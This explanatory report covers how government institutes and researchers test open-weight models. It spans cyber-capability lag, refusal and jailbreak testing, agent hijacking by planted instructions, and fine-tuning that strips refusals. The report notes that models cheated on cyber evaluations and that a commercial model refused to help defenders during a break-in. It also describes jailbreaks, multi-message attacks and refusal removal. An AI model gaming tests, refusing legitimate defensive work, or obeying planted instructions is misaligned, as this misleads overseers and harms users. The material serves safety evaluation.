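The testers ran only some of their usual cyber tests on Kimi K3 and attributed this to how the model was hosted. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability is based on one 41-task benchmark, ExploitBench, and has a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models.

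Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the leading US models, which the institutes don't name, averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 didn't reach the benchmark's highest level on any of the 41 tasks, while the best US models reached it on an average of 20. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models.

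The most important result, which averages hide, is that Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. One success in ten proves that Kimi K3 can finish, but it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access. They added that the simulation has no active defenders and contains a route that its designers deliberately included.

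Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, TechInformed reported. AISI had said it would then test the model on the same basis as GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, but no such assessment was on its list of publications in late November 2026. The joint assessment, which the institutes updated on 12 August, does not give a lag in months.

### Two scores for GLM-5.2 on one benchmark

GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score is 21.4% in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint assessment, a difference the institutes haven't explained. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the joint assessment's figure as 24.4%. CAISI's report and the joint assessment must have been published close together, because the report has 8 July on its cover but gives Z.ai's market value on 17 July.

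Chance could explain the difference between the two scores but probably doesn't. The scores differ by 3.0 points, and if each has a standard error of 0.9, the difference has a standard error of about 1.3. A change in the set-up seems more likely. For its own report, CAISI had rewritten ExploitBench to run in AISI's testing software and tuned the agent program to match the official version closely. The joint assessment has no comparable details for ExploitBench, so outsiders can't check whether the testers changed the program, the message limit or something else.

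Kimi K3's score of 32.2% is about eight points above GLM-5.2's on a like-for-like basis, but almost 11 points above the earlier figure for GLM-5.2. The models rank in the same order either way. Scores for closed models also need to be compared with care. Mythos Preview, the best model in CAISI's report, scored 57.2%, and a few weeks later the leading US models averaged 76.2%. Newer models may explain most of that rise, but a different set-up could explain part of it.

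### Why estimates of the lag differ

The research organisation Epoch AI also measures the lag, by combining many benchmarks into an index. In May, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones on its general index by an average of four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months on Epoch AI's cyber index, where Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 is the leading open-weight model.

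| Source | Open-weight model | Tests | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Four domains | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
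| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best available since January 2026 | General index | Varies | 4 months on average |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | Closed frontier | 6–7 months |

Some of the variation comes from what the tests cover, but not in a consistent direction. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier on cyber tasks than overall, whereas Epoch AI found a longer lag on cyber tasks than overall. Timing may matter, because two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen since it began testing, which left open-weight models further behind.

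Training data might also explain why Kimi K3's general scores are strong but its cyber scores are weak. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained the model partly on answers from Anthropic's Claude models, as a White House adviser has alleged. Anthropic's filters block advanced cyber requests, so those answers would have taught Kimi K3 little about the subject. Alternatively, Moonshot may have put less effort into cyber training.

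Even a single institute's overall figures aren't strictly comparable. CAISI used 16 benchmarks for V4 Pro and 15 for GLM-5.2, and the 15 described in the later report don't include the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, on which V4 Pro had done badly. Part of the apparent improvement from eight months to six could come from dropping that test.

Results also depend heavily on whether developers can see the questions. In a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, open models were about four to six months behind on the nine public ones and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. The obvious explanation is that open-model developers train on the public questions, or on very similar material, more than closed-model developers do. Hosting may also contribute, because people who run private benchmarks often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions from the developer, and a badly configured host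 can lower an open model's score. CAISI avoids most of that problem by running the weights itself and first reproducing published scores, and V4 Pro still did relatively badly on the unpublished tests.

How a model is prompted and run can affect its score as much as the choice of benchmark. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them, which would make the true lag a little shorter. In separate work, AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes both its measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to advance. Cheating can also make scores too high. AISI found it in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so completing a task doesn't always show that a model has the skill being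 tested.

Finally, the estimated lag depends on which closed model counts as a match. On AISI's chart of the narrow tasks, V4 Pro falls between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, as the newsletter Import AI (2026) points out. The lag is five months if Opus 4.5 is the match and eight months, which is CAISI's figure, if GPT-5 is. The estimate depends just as much on how matching is defined. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, and Kimi K3 completed it in July. By that standard the lag was three months, although Kimi K3 was much less reliable than the best closed models and reached far fewer steps on average.

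All of these estimates measure how long open models took to match a closed model they have already caught up with, so they don't show when open models will match today's best closed model. AISI makes this point about its own study, which found a four-month lag behind Opus 4.6 but can't be used to predict when open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made. Defenders may have more or less than four months before that happens.

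### Assessments since August 2026

Public testing of new open-weight models has slowed in the US. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), and Congress began asking in August why the office's reports on AI systems had stopped. The office has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In late November, the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the news item on the office's page.

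In October Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with CAISSI and keeps private. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it, and the best were about 67% accurate, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. On 24 November CAISSI asked for public comments on the draft guidance in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" is the administration's term for AI, and uplift is the extra help that a model gives its user. The benchmark and the guidance could improve later tests, but neither is an assessment of a particular open-weight model.

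AISI has kept publishing, mostly about closed models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results on a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. Both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI expects to test models from other developers later, so nobody can yet calculate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on this test.

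In October, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to Kimi K3, and said that it would publish the weights by 4 November. It had removed cyber-related material from the model's training data so that the release wouldn't advance the frontier of cyber capability. On Moonshot's own benchmark, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, but still beat its predecessor. The Indian Express article *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* noted that nobody had independently verified the results. A government institute could check Moonshot's claim once it had the weights.

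### Which models the institutes chose

AISI chose GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI has also chosen leading models, specifically Chinese ones. It started with several DeepSeek models in September 2025, when NIST (2025) reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January. In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it judged the most capable Chinese model at its release. It then tested V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The office's formal task, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes comparing American systems with those of "adversaries", so its choice of Chinese models is partly about international competition.

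Testing the leading open-weight models is an efficient use of a small budget. If the best one can't do something dangerous, an ordinary weaker model probably can't either, so a single result sets a rough upper limit for many untested models. This limit doesn't hold for models trained for one purpose. A modest model fine-tuned on security work could beat a stronger general model on those tasks, but testers choosing the most capable release would never consider it. The leaders' scores also don't show how far below the limit a particular small model is, or whether it is already good enough to do harm.

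Testing more models would require computing power as well as staff. MeriTalk reported that NIST had asked companies whether they could host open-weight models for CAISI, which needed outside hosting for its evaluations. A small model needs much less hardware, but staff still have to configure it, check it against published scores and review what it did.

The published work is also much stronger on cyber than on other dangerous abilities. AISI's lag study covers only cyber. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 general science questions, but its test on sensitive biology measured only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct.

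## Tests of refusals and resistance to attack in models as released

A capability test measures what a model can do, while a safeguard test measures which harmful requests it complies with and how much effort it takes to overcome a refusal. The results can differ because a weak model may comply with every request but give useless answers, while a strong one may refuse most of the harmful tasks it could do well.

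### How a safeguard test works

The tester sends the model a set of harmful requests and passes the replies to a grader, which can be a person but is usually another language model with written marking instructions. The compliance rate is the share of requests the model goes along with. The tester then repeats the requests with adversarial prompting, which means rewording them or adding text to get past the model's safety training. A prompt that succeeds is called a jailbreak. If compliance rises from 5% to 60%, the safety training stops most of these requests from casual users but fewer than half from somebody who has looked up a jailbreak.

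A model can do well on plain requests and badly on adversarial ones, or the reverse. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro…* (Ma et al., 2026) describes both kinds of test on the same frontier models, most of which showed trade-offs between the two.

CAISI followed this pattern when it tested GLM-5.2's cyber safeguards. It wrote 30 single-message requests on subjects such as attack planning, sabotage and evading security software. Many cyber tasks are dual-use, needed by both attackers and defenders, so CAISI gave every request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It then tried 30 publicly available jailbreaks on each model and reported the result for whichever worked best.

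CAISI used grading models to judge whether each reply fully complied, and counted the relevant keywords in it using a separate marking scheme for each question. The keyword count matters because a jailbroken model may agree to a request and then give a vague answer. Even the best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's replies less detailed.

Thirty requests is a small sample. If a model complies with three of them, its true compliance rate on similar requests could be from about 2% to 27%. A sample this size is enough to tell a model that nearly always refuses from one that nearly always complies, but not to rank two models that both usually refuse.

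Testers also need to make each request more than once. If a model refuses a request four times out of five, and each attempt is independent, somebody who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.8⁵). The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI saw DeepSeek V4 Pro refuse occasionally, but the refusals didn't hold when testers repeated the request. With a closed model, the company might at least notice somebody who keeps trying.

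### Why GLM-5.2 refused most requests in one test and none in another

GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 malicious requests, with or without a jailbreak. CAISI also gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, in which a model receives a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw, plus the patch that fixes it, and tries to build a working attack. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed before it refused or a filter stopped it, up to 300. GLM-5.2 never refused. With only ten tasks, its true refusal rate could be as high as about a quarter, but the difference from the first test is too large to be due to chance.

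The French nonprofit SaferAI also tested GLM-5.2 and recorded no refusals on offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. The article compares the two models' refusals only on cyber tasks, so it doesn't show whether the models differed on biology tasks.

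SaferAI's result agrees with CAISI's second test but appears to contradict the first, probably because the testers framed the work differently. CAISI's 30 questions stated a malicious purpose, while a benchmark task usually describes a technical problem and asks for a solution. A security researcher who wants to prove that a flaw is serious may do exactly the same work as a criminal. A model that has learned to refuse mainly when a request sounds malicious will therefore refuse the questions but attempt the benchmark tasks. Working in many small steps may also make refusal less likely, because each step looks like ordinary programming. CAISI changed both the purpose and the format between its two tests, so its results can't separate these effects.

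A model's overall refusal rate therefore depends on the mix of requests in the test. Suppose a model refuses 90% of openly malicious questions and no neutrally worded tasks. A tester would report a refusal rate of 90% using only the malicious questions, 45% using equal numbers of each, and zero using only the neutral tasks. All three rates are correct, but zero is probably closest to what a competent attacker would encounter, since the attacker has no reason to reveal the plan to the model.

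GLM-5.3, the next version, seems to behave similarly. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai says it has systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and that it trains the model to reject malicious tasks. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that the security company Irregular nevertheless recorded no refusals when it ran GLM-5.3 through simulated attacks with several dependent stages. Screening and monitoring are normally part of the system around a model, so a tester who runs only the weights wouldn't encounter them.

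Refusing every neutral-sounding task would also block legitimate work. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) describes how Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 during a break-in after a commercial frontier model refused to help. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos told reporters that this was overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. A model that refuses everybody gets the best score on a test made up entirely of harmful requests. The test also needs a matching set of legitimate requests, including some that sound alarming, to show how much legitimate work the model refuses.

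### Biology questions

In CAISI's biology test, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI didn't grade accuracy, so a confident wrong answer could count as a safeguard failure even if it gave the user no real help.

The comparison with American models also depends on filters. CAISI ran Claude and GPT models with the filters that the public gets, including specialised biology filters where the developer had set them up. It ran GLM-5.2 and the other open-weight models without added filters, as somebody hosting them at home would. This is the right comparison for judging which system is easier to misuse, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from Z.ai's safety training and how much from the absence of a filter. Repeating the biology test on the American models with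 their filters off would help separate the two, and CAISI already had unfiltered versions for its capability tests.

### Resistance to hijacking

An AI agent that reads email or documents can come across instructions an attacker has planted in them. If the agent follows those instead of its user's instructions, the attacker has hijacked it. The user is the victim of this attack, whereas in a refusal test the user makes the harmful request.

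CAISI tested this in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. It combined four attacker goals with three places to plant the instructions, and drew on 31 publicly known attacks. For each combination, it picked the attack that worked best on one set of scenarios and measured its success rate on another. This keeps an attack that did well by chance from inflating the results. CAISI mentions no such separation for the 30 jailbreaks in its refusal tests, so those figures may slightly exaggerate how well the best jailbreak works.

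None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software that repeatedly generates new attacks and tests them against a particular model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. That search covered only one attacker goal and one place to plant the instructions, with five runs. CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. Z.ai had published no results of its own on hijacking or refusals.

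GLM-5.2 would have received a perfect score if it had been tested only on the public attacks. Developers can train a model against attacks that are already on the internet, so a fixed list of attacks gets easier over time even if the model would still fail against new ones.

### Longer and more varied attacks

Attackers can also spread a request over several messages. In November 2025 Cisco published *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, which compared eight open-weight models under automated attack. Multi-message attacks succeeded 26% to 93% of the time, depending on the model, which was two to ten times as often as single-message attacks. Cisco sells products that protect AI systems from such attacks, so it benefits if customers think models need them. The models are also more than a year old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Still, the higher success rate of multi-message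 attacks is a reason for caution about tests like CAISI's, in which every malicious request was a single message.

Rewording can have an even larger effect. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, rewrote harmful requests in 20 styles and tried them on 17 model configurations. Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1% of the original requests and 91.5% of those rewritten in the style that worked best on it. The higher figure applies to someone who has already found that style, and an average user would see much less. Some styles encoded the request, so a low score may only mean that a small model couldn't decode it, rather than that it understood and refused.

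Closed models fail such tests as well. According to The Next Web, researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5, from xAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google, and discovered hundreds of universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request. Both companies can at least patch these vulnerabilities on their own services.

In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, so an independent replication would be useful. CAISI had published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities on 17 September, although its reports had generally slowed.

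### How the grader affects the ranking

Latif and colleagues also compared nine models on plain requests, using 1,200 prompts from AILuminate and 440 from SORRY-Bench, both public benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, marked each final answer as safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage it marked unsafe.

| Models | AILuminate | SORRY-Bench | Requests with a final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
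| Three commercial models | 2.5–4.3 | 3.4–5.5 | At least 94% |
| Three small Qwen2.5 and Llama models without reasoning training | 10.8–21.8 | 5.7–19.3 | At least 94% |
| VibeThinker-3B (reasoning) | 18.3 | 14.5 | 63.8% and 82.1% |
| Two 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models | 54.5–55.2 | 53.6–58.2 | At least 94% |

All three commercial models did better than all six small ones. But on SORRY-Bench, the worst commercial model and the best small one are 0.2 points apart, or about one answer out of 440. A grader that judged two borderline answers differently could reverse their order. The gap between the commercial models and the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models is about 50 points, which only a very inaccurate grader could reverse.

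Graders can also make consistent mistakes that favour one model. For example, model A might comply with 2% of harmful requests and model B with 5%. If the grader mistakes 5% of A's long refusals for harmful answers, but only 0.5% of B's one-line refusals, the measured compliance rates are 6.9% for A and 5.5% for B, so the safer model looks worse. Adding more requests won't fix this, because the grader keeps making the same mistake. Checking a sample by hand might, but models produced the labels in this audit and people didn't validate them.

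Some graders disagree because they measure different things. Besides Claude Haiku, the audit used a grader built on Mistral-7B, which checked whether a model had fulfilled the request, and Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier whose judgements went into a grade from Excellent to Poor. A model that writes a one-sided political essay on request has fulfilled it, even if a safety grader classifies the essay as safe. Latif and colleagues warn against treating absolute rates from different graders as interchangeable.

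The graders agreed more about changes within a model. Alibaba's Qwen3 models let users switch step-by-step reasoning on or off without changing the weights. With reasoning on, the unsafe rate as graded by Claude Haiku rose at all four sizes tested, although the rise at the largest size was too small to be sure of. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, it rose from 31.7% to 40.8%. The Mistral-based grader also found more compliance at every size, and the Llama Guard grade fell at three of them. Because any user can change this setting and it affects the result, a test of a model "as released" should cover both modes.

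Results also depend on whether the grader reads the model's reasoning or only its final answer. Open-weight reasoning models usually show their reasoning, which can contain harmful information even when the final answer is a refusal. When Latif and colleagues counted harmful material in either place, turning reasoning on raised the unsafe rate by 5 to 13 points.

Unsafe-response rates also depend on how replies with no final answer are counted. VibeThinker-3B gave a final answer to only about 766 of the 1,200 AILuminate prompts, and 140 of those answers were unsafe. That is 18.3% of the answers, which is towards the worse end of the range for the small models without reasoning training, but 11.7% of all the prompts, which is close to the best of them. If every missing answer would have been unsafe, the rate would be about 48%. None of these figures is a refusal rate, because a reply that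 reached the output limit before giving an answer doesn't count as a refusal.

Models can rank in a different order when a test is repeated with the same grader and settings. In a later experiment, Latif and colleagues twice tested VibeThinker-3B and several retrained versions of it, with the software always choosing the most likely next token. One retrained version scored 3.0 points less safe than the original in the first run and 5.5 points safer in the second. For their main results, they switched to eight randomly sampled replies per prompt, which makes differences of a few points easier to trust.

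### What refusal rates show when users can remove refusals

All of these tests are limited when the weights are public, because somebody who wants help with an attack can retrain the model to stop refusing or download a copy that another person has already altered. Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, reports that GLM-5.3 as released refused about as often as Anthropic's own models in one of the company's tests, but rarely refused after its weights were altered. CAISI calls its own safeguard results a lower bound because they cover only misuse through prompting.

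The objection is right about determined misuse. A regulator asking what a capable criminal could do with GLM-5.2 should look at its capability scores and assume that it will refuse nothing. Rankings based on refusals can mislead here. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) grades nine developers partly on how their models respond to harmful requests, and Z.ai comes fourth with 59.3 points, ahead of Google with 50.9. But users can remove the refusals from Z.ai's published weights, which they can't do with a closed Gemini model.

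A bad score is still evidence of misuse risk. If a model complies with plainly worded harmful requests, people can misuse it even if they lack the skill or time to alter it, or would never look for an altered copy. A good score doesn't show that the risk is low, because someone may be able to remove the refusals in an afternoon or download a copy that already lacks them.

Most people aren't trying to misuse a model. Someone in distress may ask a chatbot about self-harm, or a curious teenager may ask how to make something dangerous, and they get the released model's default response. Much use may be of this kind. Jensen Huang, whose company NVIDIA sells the chips that run these models, estimates that open models account for roughly 70% of the tokens people use (cited by Latif and colleagues). Refusal rates describe how a model will respond to these users, provided that the tester used realistic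 requests in the users' languages. The language can matter a lot, as Savoldi and colleagues found about twice as many unsafe answers outside English in their speech tests.

Companies that host open-weight models for customers also need these results. Their customers can write any prompt but usually can't change the weights, so the model's own refusals remain in place. The host can add a filter, such as Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that Mistral released for screening text and images. Testing the model without the filter shows what the filter has to catch, and testing it again with the filter shows whether the filter catches it.

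The objection is weakest against hijacking tests, because the person who plants instructions in an email can't retrain the agent that reads it, and the agent's owner has good reason to keep its defences. The owner might still weaken them by accident while fine-tuning the model for another purpose, so a hijacking result for the original may not hold for a modified copy.

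## Experiments that alter a model before testing it

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it as released, edit it so that it stops refusing requests, train it further on a particular subject, or connect it to a web browser and other software. People will use all of these versions, but most developers test only the one they release. Altered copies appear quickly. In The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the creator of a free program for removing refusals says that people have used it to make more than 3,500 models, which have been downloaded 13 million times. He removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

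Testers need to estimate how capable a model could become if someone with a given amount of skill, money and data altered it. In a worst-case fine-tuning test, they retrain the model as a determined misuser might and then measure its capability. They can try only a few of the possible alterations, so their best result is a lower bound on what a misuser could achieve. How close it comes to the real worst case depends on the testers' skill and budget.

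Testers also want to know how much the release would add to what people can already download. A model that gives dangerous help after retraining adds little risk if an equally capable one is already public.

### How OpenAI retrained gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to estimate both for gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. OpenAI imagined an adversary with technical expertise, data on the dangerous subject and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of extra training on a finished one. OpenAI then took the adversary's role and trained the model with its own reinforcement learning software, which lets a model attempt tasks and rewards it for good results.

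The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its scores on general science questions stayed about the same. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, they had it practise on 264 challenges from hacking competitions and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

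They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability in both areas. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

On one set of long-form questions about creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, so the score gave no information about what the model knew. After retraining, it scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20%. But the retrained model still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for that.

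Retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology benchmarks and lower on the other three. On four more tests, run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

Retraining made much less difference to cyber ability. The score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals revealed no hidden ability. The retrained model didn't try the browser in 74% of its attempts, and most of its failures came from general problems such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts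 per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be feasible for an attacker searching published code for flaws, but probably not for one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability available from open models but wouldn't advance the frontier much. This conclusion contributed to its decision to release the model, as did its judgements about likely attackers and available safeguards.

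The estimate could still be too low. The training sets were small and had gaps (the cyber set contained no previously unknown flaws in real software), and the tools around the model were simple. The researchers also didn't try to restore the hazardous biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

Wallace and colleagues also note a weakness in judging a release by what it adds. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its release changes little, even as open models as a group become dangerous. Open models have since become far better at cyber tasks. In 2025, every model OpenAI had evaluated was well below its High level for cyber. Ahmed reports that in Anthropic's tests in 2026, GLM-5.3 built complete working attacks in 50 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

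### What METR could check

OpenAI asked outsiders to review the method before it ran the final experiments. One was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI showed METR an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial of the method on o4-mini, a closed model. METR did no testing of its own and didn't see results for gpt-oss until later.

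METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, the benchmark on errors in laboratory protocols. The earlier o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the three other biology evaluations, so ProtocolQA seemed likely to determine whether OpenAI would rate a new model High. OpenAI's version of the benchmark overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and reran every model. OpenAI also added the training material with deliberate errors, stated its assumptions about the adversary, and reported results for a version of gpt-oss with only the refusals removed, so that readers could tell refusal from inability.

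OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's table lists eight as implemented, and the ninth may be the urgent recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed. METR had asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't disclose them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore examine how OpenAI measured the model but can't check whether the result was below the company's limit.

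OpenAI also kept the review narrow. It would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, or what an adversary with more resources could do, such as one who builds on a model that a biology start-up has extensively retrained for honest reasons and published. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions didn't change.

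This review provides some assurance about the method, and it led to at least one correction that affected the scores, but it provides much less assurance about the conclusion. Although anyone can now download and retrain gpt-oss, outsiders don't have OpenAI's internal data or training software, so a weaker result from them wouldn't show much about whether the conclusion is right.

### Giving every model the same preparation

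OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but tested the three open-weight rivals without retraining them, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the others than it was. This makes the comparison a bad way to rank the models. For a company deciding whether to release a model, however, the error is on the cautious side, because a rival that matches the retrained gpt-oss without any retraining must be at least as capable.

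In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried to compare models' ordinary abilities more fairly. Models differ in how much material resembling a particular test was in their training data, so a weaker model may score higher because it has had more practice. To give every model the same practice, they fine-tuned each of 61 models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on the training questions from each of 24 benchmarks. They then tested each of the resulting 1,464 fine-tuned models on separate questions from the same benchmark.

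They then checked whether the benchmarks ranked the models in the same order, using a statistic called Kendall's tau. It looks at every possible pair of models and asks whether two benchmarks agree on which is better:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau averaged 0.52 without the extra training and 0.76 with it, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The 61 models form 1,830 pairs. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.52 means that two benchmarks rank roughly 440 of those model pairs in opposite orders, and a tau of 0.76 means that they do so for roughly 220.

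The change was largest for benchmarks that had looked like outliers. NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions, had an average tau with the other benchmarks of 0.23 before training and 0.74 after.

This matters for open-weight models because many people download them to adapt them. Someone choosing a model to fine-tune for legal work, or for something harmful, cares more about how well it will perform afterwards than about its current score. Someone who runs the model unchanged still needs the current score.

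It isn't clear how well the method would work for dangerous capabilities. All 24 benchmarks are harmless, and most are multiple-choice. Each has at least 1,000 training questions. Few tests of dangerous knowledge are likely to have that many, and publishing a large set of worked answers would be hazardous. Zhang and colleagues also dropped six benchmarks that behaved oddly during fine-tuning, for instance because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve. That is sensible, but it means the improvement in tau applies only to tasks where fine-tuning works.

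### Whether larger models have a larger safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, made a cheaper kind of test. They removed the refusals from models of many sizes and didn't try to make them more capable. Their software first estimates a model's "effective dangerous capability":

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on related knowledge questions × rate of compliance with dangerous requests

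It calculates this before and after removing the safeguards, and the difference is the safety gap. The accuracy figure comes from a public multiple-choice benchmark on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its questions are mostly harmless, so models rarely refuse them. The compliance figure comes from a separate set of 1,111 openly dangerous requests. A direct test would need dangerous questions with correct answers, but Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such benchmark and thought publishing one could be a serious security risk.

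They tested Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. The gap grew with model size in both families. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Compliance was typically below 5% before the safeguards were removed and as high as 95% afterward. If those rates applied to every model, the gap would be 0.9 times the accuracy, or about 0.50 for the smallest Llama and 0.77 for the largest.

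The gap therefore grows mainly because larger models contain more knowledge. The safety training had suppressed that knowledge without removing it, so a test of the released models would have shown nearly the same low danger at every size.

Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%, and a model that knew nothing but complied with every request would score 0.25 on the proxy. This inflates the small models' figures more than the large ones', so the real growth with size is probably steeper than the growth in the proxy. Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that a model handles dangerous questions as well as the harmless ones used for the accuracy score. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy will be too high if the model does worse on the dangerous questions.

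The paper lists other limits too. Two model families can't establish a general rule, and neither family had safeguards designed to withstand retraining. Removing refusals by fine-tuning also lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 points, with smaller drops in larger models. Removing them by editing the weights directly did almost no harm.

In the 2025 experiments, refusals seemed to improve with size about as fast as knowledge did. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) casts some doubt on this. It attacked a wider range of models without altering their weights and found no general relationship between size and resistance to attack. In some families, including Llama and Qwen, the larger models did worse. This affects the part of the calculation that covers models before they are altered, but it doesn't contradict the main result, which depends on larger models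 having more knowledge to uncover.

### Altered models in 2026

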